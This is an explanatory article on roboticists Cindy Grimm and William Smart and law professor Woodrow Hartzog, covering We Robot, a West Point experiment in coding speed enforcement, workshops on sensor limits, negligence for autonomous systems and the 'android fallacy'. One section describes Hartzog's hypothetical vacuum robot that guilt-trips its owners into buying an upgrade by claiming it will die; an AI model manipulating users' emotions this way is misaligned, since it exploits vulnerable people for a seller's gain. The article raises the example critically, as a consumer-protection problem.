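# Cindy Grimm, William Smart and Woodrow Hartzog on robots and the law

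## The three authors and the conference that brought them together

Cindy Grimm and William Smart are roboticists at Oregon State University, and Woodrow Hartzog is a professor of privacy and technology law at Boston University. All three study how the law should respond when a robot harms someone. They have taught at We Robot, a yearly conference on law, policy and robotics, where Grimm and Smart showed lawyers how robots work and Hartzog taught engineers how the law works. They have also co-written two papers on who is at fault when an autonomous system does damage. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a robot vacuum cleaner, uses sensor data to choose its actions without a person directing each step.

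The two papers rest on a few ideas from tort law, the branch of law that decides who pays for an injury. A court ordinarily leaves the loss with the victim unless it finds a good reason to shift it to someone else. The usual reason is fault, meaning that the other party behaved culpably. Negligence is a kind of fault in which a party fails to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Smart, Grimm and Hartzog ask how negligence can apply to people who build autonomous systems, since they often cannot foresee what their machines will do.

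Smart trained in computer science and robotics at Dundee, Edinburgh and Brown, and moved from Washington University in St. Louis to Oregon State in 2012. His 2016 biography in We Robot's *Workshop Organizers* mentions recent work on robots for people with severe motor disabilities. He came to the conference asking how much lawyers know about real robots and how much roboticists know about law. He and Grimm also ask the more technical question of why a robot's sensors do not capture what people think they do. Hartzog had been a trademark attorney and had clerked at the Electronic Privacy Information Center before he became a law professor in Alabama. He wanted to know what happens to a law when a machine enforces it.

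### We Robot

Three law professors founded the conference: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. They wanted lawyers and engineers to think together, and early, about the conflicts that robots would bring, according to Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has reported on nearly every meeting, in net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). The first meeting, held in Miami in 2012, discussed the basic question of what difference robots make. In net.wars' *Catoptromancy*, Grossman recalls that Smart, who was there, observed that a modern washing machine is smarter than a Roomba, and that an iPhone is smarter than either but cannot affect the physical world.

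The conference gives its papers a discussant, who comments on the work and opens the debate. On the We Robot (2016) programme, every paper in the main sessions had one, although two papers on vehicles shared theirs. Many of the pairings crossed fields. A scholar from MIT's business school discussed a paper on privacy and healthcare robots, and Kerr, a lawyer who also held a post in philosophy, discussed one of Smart's. But Froomkin, a law professor, discussed a paper on robots in American law by Calo, who is also a law professor. The organisers' call for the 2023 meeting, in BU Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023), also particularly encouraged co-authors from different fields.

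### Hartzog's experiment with a speed limit

Hartzog also presented a paper at the first meeting, "Confronting Automated Law Enforcement", with colleagues from the United States Military Academy at West Point. It discussed the problems of handing police work to computers. They returned in April 2013, at Stanford, to present an experiment, "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?". Hartzog wrote that paper with Lisa Shay and Gregory Conti, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at West Point, and John Nelson, who taught English and philosophy there.

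They picked speeding because it looks like the easiest sort of law to program. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, explains that speeding is a strict liability offence in the criminal sense, which means the prosecutor has to show that the driver went too fast, but not what the driver knew or intended. A program seems to need only to compare the car's speed with the limit.

Fifty-two programmers, working independently, each wrote software that counted speeding violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. The researchers gave them speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a dataset of speed limits. They asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another its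 intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers also explained the specification aloud.

Beyer (2023) reports the results in *Can We Harness AI?*, an article for Hartzog's law school. They cover a 66-minute drive by a fairly law-abiding driver, who seldom went over the limit and always stayed within 10 miles per hour of it. The letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets, while the intent-of-the-law group issued one. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

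Some of that gap comes from the design, since the researchers had told the two groups to do different things. But the instructions alone do not explain a number like 498. A police officer with a speed gun takes a reading or two, whereas the car's computer supplied a continuous stream of them. The programmers had to decide whether each reading over the limit was a separate offence or an unbroken run of them counted once, and whether the length of the run made the offence worse. They also had to decide how much tolerance to allow. Officers commonly ignore the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit, and the data gave a good reason to do the same, because on hilly ground the car drifted over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at it. None of the programmers had legal training, but each of them settled these questions by finishing the program.

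Hartzog told Ars Technica that the law ordinarily leaves "wiggle room" for discretion after the fact, whereas the designers of automated enforcement have to predict the different circumstances in advance. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, reported the Stanford audience's objection in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Human enforcement already suffers from error, bias and corruption, they argued, so a system without human judgment would not obviously be worse. Hartzog and Conti answered that imperfect enforcement leaves a healthy amount of discretion. Their paper gives a second answer, which seems stronger. A program applies its rule identically to everybody, but the rule includes whatever its programmer assumed, so a biased assumption affects every driver. Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that this was already happening with tax software,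 whose design involves many judgments that the tax authorities accept more or less without question.

When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that their programs policed, all but one said no. The other said yes, on condition that she could build in an exception for herself.

This was a small study, with student programmers and data from one commute, and an experienced contractor might have produced more consistent software. That would probably not have reassured the authors, who warned against outsourcing the job at all because details that look minor to a programmer turn out to be decisions for someone with the authority to make rules. They recommended that a standards body oversee such systems, that the code stay open to inspection, and that the responsible public body write a software specification and test the result rigorously. Hartzog later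 proposed specification and testing, with Grimm and Smart, for robots in general.

Hartzog and the West Point group developed the law enforcement argument further after discussing it at We Robot in 2014. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can automate all three stages. The camera photographs the car, a computer looks up the owner from the licence plate, and a machine prints and mails the ticket. They propose that whoever automates one stage should deliberately keep or add human involvement at another. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would be lenient and would miss most violations, so on this view perfect enforcement would change what those laws do.

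### Smart's survey of the conference

Smart gathered evidence at the same 2013 meeting, on the people in the room. He invited participants to answer questions about the basics of robotics and about some of the legal issues around it. They identified themselves as roboticists, legal scholars, policy scholars or "other". He presented the results three years later as the last paper of the 2016 conference, under the title *What do We Really Know About Robots and the Law?*

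His abstract opens with a flattering picture of the conference, in which legal scholars give sage advice about robots, roboticists hypothesise about law, and ideas flow back and forth. He then asks whether any of this is true and how much each side knows about the other's subject. He answers "not as much or as well as they should", and says that nobody at the conference knows as much as they think. He promises concrete suggestions for how the two sides can teach each other, with the modest aim that scholars who caricature a colleague's field should be at least 80% right.

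The abstract gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the gap was or whether the lawyers or the roboticists did worse. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on robots and law, so lawyers and engineers who did not attend probably knew less about each other's work. Hartzog's experiment had given an idea of the harm such ignorance can cause, since his programmers guessed wherever they didn't know the law, and their guesses directly affected the tickets.

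### The 2016 workshops

Two days before Smart presented his survey, We Robot held a day of workshops in Miami to introduce people to disciplines other than their own. The four workshops ran one after another so that participants could attend them all. Hartzog taught the law of robotics in the morning and Smart taught the technology in the afternoon, each in a session he had organised himself. Kate Darling covered the social side, and Dan Siciliano of Stanford Law School covered finance.

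Hartzog called his session "Juris Machina". According to We Robot's announcement, *Woodrow Hartzog on 'Juris Machina'*, he planned to start with what a tort is and whether a robot can commit one, then cover the federal agencies that matter to robot builders, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. He also planned to ask whether lawmakers should write specific, intricate rules for robots or just require robots to "act reasonable".

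That last choice is directly relevant to the later papers. A duty to act reasonably is the core of negligence, and a court can apply it to a robot's builder only if someone can say what a careful builder would have done. Lawyers cannot work that out alone, and Smart's session, "The Robot Revolution has been Rescheduled (until we can debug the sensors)", supplied some of the knowledge they lacked. He made his point by having audience members act as the parts of a robot.

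### Joint papers and separate roles

The three were writing together by 2017. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (2018) cites their 2017 text on fault, which was probably an early version of the article they published in a law journal in 2021. The 2018 paper, which appeared at a conference on AI and ethics, sets out a method for engineers, while the 2021 article addresses courts and lawmakers. Hartzog was at Northeastern University in Boston when both came out.

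These two papers are the only known writing by all of them together, though the three have shared a conference since its early years. Most of the collaboration has been teaching, and Smart and Grimm regularly teach together. They led a workshop on sensors at Stanford in 2018, and Grossman calls their demonstrations a mainstay of the conference. Hartzog has contributed in other ways. In 2021, when the workshops dealt with the regulation of delivery robots, he supplied the question that became the title of Grossman's report, "Is the juice worth the squeeze?"

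All three took part in the 2023 meeting, which Boston University School of Law and the MIT Media Lab hosted together. At the workshop on 28 September, Smart ran a session called "Pretend you are a Robot" and Grimm introduced Law-botics, a lunchtime game in which players tried to launch a robot delivery company. Hartzog, by then at Boston University, opened the main conference the next morning with a paper on scale in robotics and AI law, written with another law professor, Mark McKenna. Hartzog and Smart also sat on the programme committee.

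We Robot skipped 2024 to return to its original April dates. At the 2025 conference in Windsor, Ontario, Jason Millar of the University of Ottawa and the roboticist AJung Moon took over the kind of demonstration that Smart and Grimm had made familiar, with six people playing one robot.

The conference moved to Europe in April 2026, when the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS) brought it to Berlin. The We Robot (2026) programme lists Hartzog and Smart on the committee, but not Grimm. Beforehand, RAILS advertised a webinar with Hartzog for 13 April, on a paper he had written with his Boston colleague Jessica Silbey. According to the summary in We Robot's *WeRobot 2026*, Hartzog and Silbey argue that the design of AI erodes human expertise, bypasses normal decision-making and leaves people more isolated, and that over time this destroys civic institutions such as universities, journalism and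 the rule of law. This claim is much broader than any in the papers on fault, and Grimm and Smart did not co-write the paper that makes it.

The next meeting is due to take place in Oxford from 22 to 24 April 2027. The university's Institute for Ethics in AI is hosting it, and Keri Grieman, a researcher in AI and law there, is the chair. The institute's *We Robot 2027* lists three programme committee members so far, all from Oxford.

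## How they show lawyers what a robot senses and does

Smart and Grimm teach lawyers about robots mostly by having them act as a robot. Smart's 2013 survey led him to think that people at the conference knew less about each other's fields than they supposed. The workshops focus on the difference between what a sensor measures and what people assume it measures. A sensor turns a physical effect, such as reflected light, into numbers that software can use.

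### The 2018 workshop

Smart and Grimm told their audience at Stanford in 2018 that "all sensors are terrible." Grossman described the session in Pelican Crossing's *Late, noisy, and wrong*. Smart made four points on one slide: it is all maths and physics, there is no intelligence, it is just a computer program, and sensors turn physics into numbers. The last point surprised Grossman, who had mentioned sensors in her writing for years without anyone explaining to her what they do.

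A robot's electronics can measure only electrical current, so its software has to infer pressure, light or movement from that. In a digital camera, as Smart and colleagues explain in their 2021 article, light bounces off an object, enters the lens and generates an electrical charge on a piece of silicon. Software uses the charge to estimate how much red, green and blue light arrived. This is not the same as the colour of the object, because a white ball under a red lamp can produce the same numbers as a red ball under a white lamp.

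Smart had a group of participants act out lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensor sends out a pulse, and some of the light bounces off an object and comes back. A crystal inside the sensor oscillates at a steady rate, and the electronics count the oscillations until the light returns. If the round trip takes a time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the object is *ct*/2 away. A simple counter cannot measure any time shorter than one oscillation. If the count goes up a billion times a second, light travels 30 centimetres per count, out and back, so the counter gives distances in steps of 15 centimetres. Engineers can time the pulse more finely, but this costs more. Smart and Grimm said robots don't have better sensors because of the cost and because better ones may not exist.

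They summed up sensors as "noisy, late, and wrong". A noisy sensor gives slightly different readings of the same thing. A late one describes the world as it was a moment ago. According to net.wars, the roboticist AJung Moon gave an example of lateness at the 2025 workshop. A student's robot kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres because its sensor was slow and the robot moved half a second too early, so the students had to program in a pause.

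As an example of a wrong reading, Grimm asked the workshop to imagine a knee-high robot on a sidewalk that detects legs with a time-of-flight sensor, which, like lidar, measures how long light takes to return. She and Smart had tried leg detection in an art installation and found it did not work in Portland because so many people there wore black jeans. The cloth presumably absorbed so much light that too little returned to the sensor. The failure came from the designers' assumption that legs reflect light, not from a broken sensor.

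Adding a different kind of sensor helps, although each kind has its own weaknesses. The 2021 article gives the example of a bump sensor, which stops a robot when it touches something. That doesn't help much if the robot weighs 300 pounds and is moving fast. A laser works at a distance but often misses glass and thin table legs. A camera might detect the table legs but miss a person in plaid trousers.

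The workshop also covered what software does with the numbers. If developers train a system on photographs that show Audis from only one angle, it will not recognise an Audi from another. A system trained only on pictures of Abraham Lincoln and zebrafish will label a cat as whichever of the two has numbers closer to the cat's.

### Later versions

In 2023 Smart repeated his routine with a live robot in the room. BU Law's programme invited the audience to find a coffee cup the way a robot would. Players of Grimm's Law-botics game, held over lunch, could cooperate or compete, but the delivery service they launched had to meet the community's needs. Grossman's summary of that year mentions people struggling to design a drone delivery service with any advantage over cycling couriers, which may well refer to the game.

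Ross Sowell, a computer scientist who works with Grimm and Smart, tried another variation with science journalists in Memphis. One volunteer played a programmer and guided another, who played the robot, towards a chair across a stage. The programmer could not look at the robot, and the robot could answer only yes or no. When the robot got close, Sowell quietly moved the chair, and both volunteers struggled to adjust (Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, *The robots are coming! Time for us to understand how they work*, 2022).

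When Moon and Jason Millar took over the demonstration in 2025, they built their robot from six people, with one as the brain, four as sensors and one as a separate colour sensor. They told it to find a purple shirt. The four sensors could detect only what was within reach of their outstretched fingertips, and even then they learned very little. Identifying purple was also difficult, because a typical colour sensor measures red, green and blue, and somebody has to decide which mixtures count as purple. Under some lighting, reflections make even a shiny green surface register as white. Lawyers aren't the only people who get this wrong. Moon added that many of her students program their robots into a ditch and can't understand why.

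### Why robots are hard to predict

A robot's software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But problems arise, according to the 2021 article, because several programs run at once and respond to sensor data from a changing world.

The article compares a robot with a thermostat. If you turn a thermostat up a little, you get a little more heat, and if you turn it up a lot, you get a lot more. Engineers can describe the system with three parameters, the adjustable numbers in a mathematical model. Control theory, the mathematics of such systems, lets them guarantee that a small change in a reading will have a predictable effect, at least within a specified range. Many robots now rely on neural networks, which have millions of parameters and no such guarantee. The authors claim that nobody could predict the effect of a small change to the setting without having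 seen that exact change before. This is slightly too strong, since a developer can run the network on a new input and look at the result. But she cannot try every input, which control theory makes unnecessary for a thermostat.

The other difficulty is that the numbers inside the machine do not match human concepts. Grimm, Smart and Hartzog describe a cluster of 216 pixels with red values between 234 and 245, and similar ranges for green and blue, and ask whether it is an apple or a shirt. A red photon is the same wherever it came from. People can tell the difference because they know that shirts are made of cloth, are about the size of a torso and are usually worn by someone. Software that has only the pixel values may label an apple as a person in a red shirt because the numbers are similar, even though the mistake looks absurd to a human observer.

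Even a simple robot can cause harm. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Grimm, Smart and Hartzog suggest that the sensors did not register hair as an obstacle, and that the designers may not have considered people who sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas.

Developers can reduce such surprises by restricting where a robot works, but that makes it less useful elsewhere. Otherwise they give the robot examples, test it, and give it more examples. The authors compare this process to coaching.

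### What this means for a rule written in advance

Grimm and Kristen Thomasen, a law professor, applied the lesson to legislation in *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces* (2021), using sidewalk delivery robots as their example. They start with the ideal regulation, ignoring the technology, and the most elegant robot, ignoring the law, then adjust each in turn until they have the strongest rules that still permit a viable product. Sometimes this fails because no robot can comply on its own with even the minimum rules. Grimm and Thomasen want lawyers and engineers to concentrate their research on these cases.

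They ask whether an imperfect sensor will make a robot stop out of caution or break the rule. A sensor can do both at once, as in the case of a mock ordinance that Grimm later helped write, which was used for an experiment in *An Exploration of Mock Scenarios as a Prospective Method* (Robinson, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). The ordinance bars autonomous vehicles from stopping within 15 feet of a ramp or other accessible entrance. Suppose a robot's sensors detect something ahead that might be a child. A careful designer would have programmed the robot to stop, but if it is next to a ramp, stopping is illegal and may block a wheelchair.

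The robot also has to know where it is. UT Austin AMRL's *Mobile Robot Localization* explains that GPS is too imprecise for this sort of navigation and that buildings can block it. Robots therefore work out their position from lidar, cameras and wheel rotation, but small errors in each leave the true position uncertain. A robot could stop 14 feet from a ramp when its software had calculated that it was 16 feet away.

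Grimm and Thomasen also ask how anyone could be sure that a violation came from faulty technology rather than the designer's deliberate choice. This seems the harder problem. The software has a threshold for how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the robot stops. If the threshold is low, the robot stops for shadows and delivers late. Raising it keeps deliveries on time but means the robot occasionally hits something, so a company has a commercial reason to set it high. A bystander who sees a collision cannot tell whether a sensor failed or the threshold was high. An investigator would need the code and the test records to find out.

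Perhaps this is why legislators have preferred rules that an official can check with a tape measure and a scale. *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics*, a 2022 set of slides by Grimm, Smart and colleagues, cites the paper for the point that sidewalk robot laws deal mainly with size and weight, and less with safety, privacy or liability. American rules still vary. NJDOT BPRC, a New Jersey centre for cycling and walking, notes that no uniform policies govern delivery robots on sidewalks.

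### Whether the teaching works

The slides come from a project that Grimm led and Smart co-led, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Award 2024872 was worth $500,000 and ran from September 2020 to August 2023, according to an earlier presentation by Grimm, Smart and colleagues (2021). Sowell and Ruth West (University of North Texas) led the work at their own universities. The project aimed to help lawyers and policymakers reason correctly about what robots can do and how they fail, without learning the engineering. Hartzog seems to have had no part in it, since he is not on the project's team lists and did not co-write either of the two studies below. Smart did not co-write them either.

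In the 2023 conference paper *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*, Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues tested whether people understand robots better after making them fail. For navigation, they built a tabletop hospital with a small 3D-printed robot. Participants held a tablet that showed the robot's simulated laser beams as red lines over the model, and then as a bar graph of distances. The experimenter placed the robot in two different corridors that produced the same graph, to show that the laser alone could not distinguish them. Participants also saw the laser miss a glass door and a table with thin legs.

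For object detection, participants pointed a camera at a wet floor sign, and a monitor showed a box around the sign whenever the software detected it. They then made the box disappear in five ways: by changing the distance, the angle or the light, by covering part of the sign, and by adding clutter. Other participants did neither activity in person but watched videos on a website.

The researchers tested everyone before and after with pictures of new situations. Participants had to predict which situations would make the robot fail, then choose the reason and the best fix. Beforehand, 32 people in the navigation group and 38 in the object detection group had said they were unfamiliar with the technology.

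Hands-on navigation training improved people's predictions, and it worked better than the videos. The researchers think this was because people physically caused the failures, but they concede that an experimenter's presence may have made people pay more attention. Participants had little left to learn from the object detection training because they already did well on the test beforehand. Grimm, Smart and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern on a project poster and attributed it to people's experience with apps that use computer vision.

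People with no training could often spot a failure once they had a picture of the situation in front of them, which complicates the case for the workshops. But someone drafting an ordinance has no such picture and has to think of the glass door or the black jeans herself. The study did not test whether she could. Balali and colleagues suggest that concrete physical scenarios may work better than general questions such as when a robot might get lost. They also took the demonstrations to We Robot and the Memphis meeting in 2022. More than a hundred people have tried them and the feedback was very positive, though the researchers could not collect robust data in an exhibition hall.

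Robinson and colleagues came closer to testing legal judgment, with 41 people at We Robot 2023. Everyone read the mock ordinance, which also limited weight, speed and width, required contact details on the vehicle and prohibited uploading video directly "to the cloud". Eleven people read only the ordinance. Fourteen also read about MoonBot, a company that planned to map the city by uploading video from its robots. The other 16 also read about a scooter that hit a delivery robot, and the telephone number for the robot's owner led only to a menu for ordering food.

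All three groups then rated how well the ordinance would protect safety and privacy and how far it would discourage companies from deploying robots. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the stories seemed to affect what people wanted to change. Seven of 13 MoonBot readers who suggested changes mentioned cloud uploads, compared with two of 13 scooter readers. Robinson and colleagues report that nobody thought the company in the MoonBot story had violated the ordinance and 11 thought it had not, but also that many readers considered the upload a clear violation. They may have swapped the two figures.

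The sample was small, and participants already rated their familiarity with robots at 4 out of 5 on average. The experiment also used written stories, so it did not test whether acting as a robot's laser for an afternoon helps people write better rules. Balali and colleagues had left that question for future work.

### The lesson in 2026

One claim in the 2021 article is now out of date. The authors argued that for a robot to recognise objects as reliably as a person, developers would have to encode all the background knowledge that people use, which was "simply impossible". There is too much of it, people struggle to put it into words, and it is inconsistent. For example, a hot-air balloon shaped like an apple is sort of an apple and also not one. These are good reasons why nobody could write the knowledge down by hand, but large models now learn much of it from text and images.

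Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, already help robots. In *BUMBLE* (2024), one directed a robot around whole buildings, where it had to pick out objects and press lift buttons. Robots still lack some knowledge about ordinary objects. Auburn University's *Associate professor in computer science and software engineering earns NSF award* (2026) describes a new $561,000 project on whether a robot without a spoon can work out that a butter knife will also scoop peanut butter.

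The physics of sensors has not changed, but better software can get around some of the limits it imposes. A good model can use the rest of an image to infer that a white ball is under a red lamp, much as a person would. But no model can recover a laser pulse that never came back from a pair of black jeans, so the robot would need a camera or some other sensor as well.

Sensors may no longer be the main source of error. *BUMBLE* analyses 38 failures of a robot directed by a vision-language model. Ten came from bad sensor readings or from software that wrongly divided the image into objects. Most of the others were reasoning mistakes by the model, such as picking the wrong object or pressing the wrong lift button. This was one robot, and an old one by now, but a lawyer who had learned only that sensors are terrible would have misjudged the cause of most of its failures.

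The thermostat comparison has held up better. Large models in 2026 have far more parameters than the millions the article mentioned, and their developers still cannot guarantee that a small change in input will have only a small effect on what the robot does.

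## Why they warn against describing robots as people

People often explain an unpredictable machine's behavior as they would a person's, saying that it got confused or changed its mind. Smart has argued against this habit since the first We Robot in 2012, when he and Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, presented an essay called "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" They warn that treating robots as if they were people, a mistake they call the android fallacy, could produce bad laws. Hartzog is more concerned with companies that make money when their customers treat a robot as a friend.

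### The android fallacy

Richards and Smart define a robot as a constructed system that displays both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. A Roomba meets the definition because it moves around a room and appears to choose where to go. The definition is consistent with their warning because it requires only that a machine display mental agency, not that it have any. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they say that anyone designing legislation must keep in mind that software causes this apparent agency.

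They complain in the same passage that even researchers call cameras "eyes" and say robots are "scared" of obstacles. Smart is blunter in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, where he says robots "are always going to be toasters", however sophisticated they become, and that he is wary of thinking of them as anything but "a really, really fancy hammer".

The fallacy is tempting because a robot's sensors register differences that people miss. If the room is half a degree warmer or the light has changed slightly, the robot has a different input and may do something different. To a person who notices no change, the robot seems to act on a whim. Richards and Smart argue that the inputs still determine the outputs, even when the connection is hard to trace.

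That answer needs some updating because many current models sample at random from likely outputs, so the same inputs give the same result only if the random numbers count as inputs. But randomness doesn't make a robot any more like a person, since a slot machine is random too and no court would hold it responsible for a gambler's losses.

### How a metaphor can change a case

Richards and Smart look to internet law for evidence that metaphors matter. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed their essay for Jotwell in 2014, picks out their example of wiretapping. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, but in 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the officers had not entered anyone's property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and saw no real difference between a private call and a sealed letter. The Court did not bring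 wiretapping under the Fourth Amendment until 1967, so for nearly forty years callers lacked a constitutional protection that letter writers had. Calo points out in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* that the protection a judge gives an email similarly depends on whether she sees it as a letter or a postcard.

Burkert notes that Richards and Smart discuss the legal consequences for robots only in general terms, without even listing the likely problems. Calo (2015) offers a more concrete case in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and injures someone in the street, a court may presume that the owner was careless, because this doesn't happen at well-run warehouses, and leave the owner to explain what happened. If a man jumps out of the window instead, the court asks whether he was acting within the scope of his employment. Calo then imagines a robot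 jumping out.

If the court treats the robot as a barrel, the owner has to explain what happened. If it treats the robot as an employee, the owner can argue that the robot acted on its own and that the victim should recover nothing. Richards and Smart fear this sort of result. But the human metaphor can also help the victim, because an employer pays for an employee's carelessness on the job even if the employer was careful. The barrel metaphor can also fail the victim, because the presumption against the owner applies only if the owner had exclusive control of the thing that did the harm, and some of the control over a robot may lie with the manufacturer or with several programmers.

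It is also uncertain who benefits when a robot looks human. In Burkert's summary, Richards and Smart expect people to attribute more free will to such a robot and hold its designers less responsible. Calo cites a Stanford experiment that gives this some support, in which people who carried out a task through a robot gave it more of the blame for failure, and more of the praise for success, when it looked more human. They were operators, though, and a jury might react differently. But Calo also suggests that makers of surgical robots may ask hospitals not to give the machine a name or a gender, because an injured patient who blames the robot is more likely to sue the manufacturer first.

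### What engineers say and what people expect

In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, a companion paper for engineers, Smart and Richards (2015) point out that lawyers will write the legislation and base it on their own understanding of what a robot is. Engineers therefore need to be careful about the metaphors they use with lawmakers. An engineer who says a robot "decided" to turn left is using shorthand that her colleagues understand, but a legislator may take her literally. In the statement for her federally funded project, Grimm likewise says that technical people make the problem worse when they compare robots with humans.

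The companion paper defines the android fallacy more broadly, to cover thinking of a robot as anything other than a deterministic machine. This seems too broad, because it would presumably rule out comparing a robot with a dog, which can be useful in law. The owner of a dog that has bitten someone knows that it may bite again, and Calo asks whether the owner of a robot that has hurt someone should be in the same position. The comparison depends on what the owner knew, so it doesn't require anyone to believe that the robot has a mind.

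The advice is also hard to follow. In 2021, Smart and colleagues explained that software might label an apple as a person in a red shirt because the pixel values are similar. They added that "it makes perfect sense to the autonomous system", although similar pixel values can produce this error without the system understanding anything.

In the same article, Grimm, Smart and Hartzog warn that people have unrealistic expectations of robots. They partly blame science fiction, but particularly a "simple burning desire" to automate burdensome tasks, such as the common dream of napping on the way to work. They add that the rush to innovate encourages unjustified optimism and corner-cutting. If they are right about the causes, telling people that films are unrealistic will not help much, because people will still want those tasks automated. The three would rather give companies a legal incentive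 to be honest about what their systems cannot do.

Hartzog had earlier put more weight on popular culture. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), he writes that films and books shape people's ideas of robots more than reality does, so buyers are "primed to believe" what a seller tells them. He gives the example of a fundraising video for a household robot, in which the company Robotbase simulated speech recognition that did not yet exist. Its chief executive said the video was not an actual demonstration.

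The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has long experience with misleading advertisements. It brought a case over an advertisement in which a monster truck crushed every car except a Volvo, whose frame had been reinforced beforehand. It brought another against Campbell's for putting marbles at the bottom of a bowl of soup to make it look as if it had more vegetables.

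### Hartzog's begging vacuum cleaner

Hartzog also says that people are vulnerable even when the advertising is honest, because they respond to robots socially. He repeats Kate Darling's account of a mine-clearing robot that the US military tested. The robot, which nobody had designed to arouse sympathy, had six legs, like a stick insect, and lost one each time it stepped on a mine. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he could not bear to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the exercise inhumane.

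Other designers do aim for an emotional response. MIT researchers built a small robot called Boxie to coax stories out of people, and it succeeded because it was adorable and unthreatening. Boxie at least told people it was making a film and asked them to press a button if they wanted to take part. Hartzog worries more about what roboticists call a Wizard-of-Oz setup, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself. Someone might tell such a robot a secret without realising that a stranger is listening.

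Hartzog's best-known example is based on his family's Roomba, which they named Rocco. He imagines buying a later version from a less scrupulous company, with a cute face, a voice and a personality. It asks how the family are feeling and jokes about its job, and they grow attached to it over the years. One day it begins to splutter, looks up at him and says that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Hartzog hopes he could resist, but doubts that every consumer could, particularly children and the elderly. At We Robot in 2018, he was still using the example of a vacuum cleaner that begs for an upgrade.

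Hartzog thinks the FTC can deal with such machines under its existing power to stop deceptive and unfair trade practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, to the consumer's detriment. Rocco's plea might be deceptive, because a vacuum cleaner cannot die. But the company could change the script to say that Rocco will stop working without the upgrade, which might well be true and would put much the same pressure on the family.

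The FTC's power over unfair practices may therefore be more useful. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC objects to sellers who unreasonably create or exploit an obstacle to a consumer's free choice. One of its examples is a seller who takes a household appliance apart for "inspection" and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Rocco's maker would be doing something similar by exploiting the family's affection.

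Even so, Hartzog calls this the murkiest area of robotics for the FTC, because it is hard to say consistently when emotional persuasion becomes exploitation. Human salespeople use charm too, but he argues that robots differ because they feel no shame and never tire, and because one design decision can affect thousands or even millions of people.

Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, found Hartzog's article an extremely useful guide to what the FTC can do, but thought it might be counterproductive to call any single agency the best. Hartzog wanted the FTC to lead while working with other agencies, so the two disagree less than this may suggest.

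### Whether a robot can be both a tool and a companion

None of this contradicts Smart's view that a robot is a tool, because Hartzog is describing the people who live with the robot. Rocco's owner could know that Rocco is a machine and still buy the upgrade. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021), a philosophy paper, combines the two positions: robots are tools, people's emotional reactions can make them more useful, and those reactions are not direct evidence that robots deserve rights.

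The two accounts are compatible on appearance, though they seem to conflict. Richards and Smart say it would be "a grave mistake" to base legislation on a robot's form instead of its function. Hartzog asks whether robots with personalities and faces should be subject to different rules from "simple boxes with wheels". Two vacuum cleaners could have the same motors and sensors, but only one might have a face and plead for upgrades. They are equally likely to suck up the hair of someone asleep on the floor, so a safety rule should treat them the same. But the one with the face is much better at selling upgrades, which makes its form part of its function. A consumer protection rule that took account of the face would therefore be consistent with what Richards and Smart say.

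Hartzog calls lying robots "decepticons" and says that robots, unlike inanimate objects, can make "their own representations". Smart would presumably object that a company makes the representation and uses the robot to deliver it. Hartzog's proposals don't depend on the phrase, since he wants the FTC to act against companies, but a company's lawyer might use it to argue that the robot was responsible for the lie.

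Darling has suggested protecting the robots themselves instead, partly because of what harming them does to people. Such a law would not necessarily rest on the android fallacy either, as long as its purpose was to protect people.

### Objections to the tool metaphor

In *A Horse of a Different Color*, Calo quotes Richards and Smart's statement that robots are "no different in essence than a hammer" as an example of the view that robots need no special legal treatment. His longer article argues that they do, partly because people are "hardwired" to react to them as social beings. In a well-known 1944 experiment, people attributed social roles even to simple moving shapes. Calo adds that the effect persists over time and does not depend on familiarity with the technology. If so, Smart and Grimm's workshops can teach lawyers how a robot works without changing how they feel about it. Calo acknowledges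 that Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, considers the effect overrated.

Calo gives the example of people who take risks to save a robot, as soldiers have reportedly done. Courts do not ordinarily compensate people for injuries they suffer while rescuing their possessions, including pets. Calo asks whether that rule is still fair when an owner's attachment to a machine is deep and predictable, especially if a company designed the machine to produce it. Richards and Smart could agree to change the rule without giving up their position, because the reason for changing it is the owner's behaviour. But a lawmaker who thought of robots only as tools like hammers would probably never consider the question, because people don't risk injury to save a hammer.

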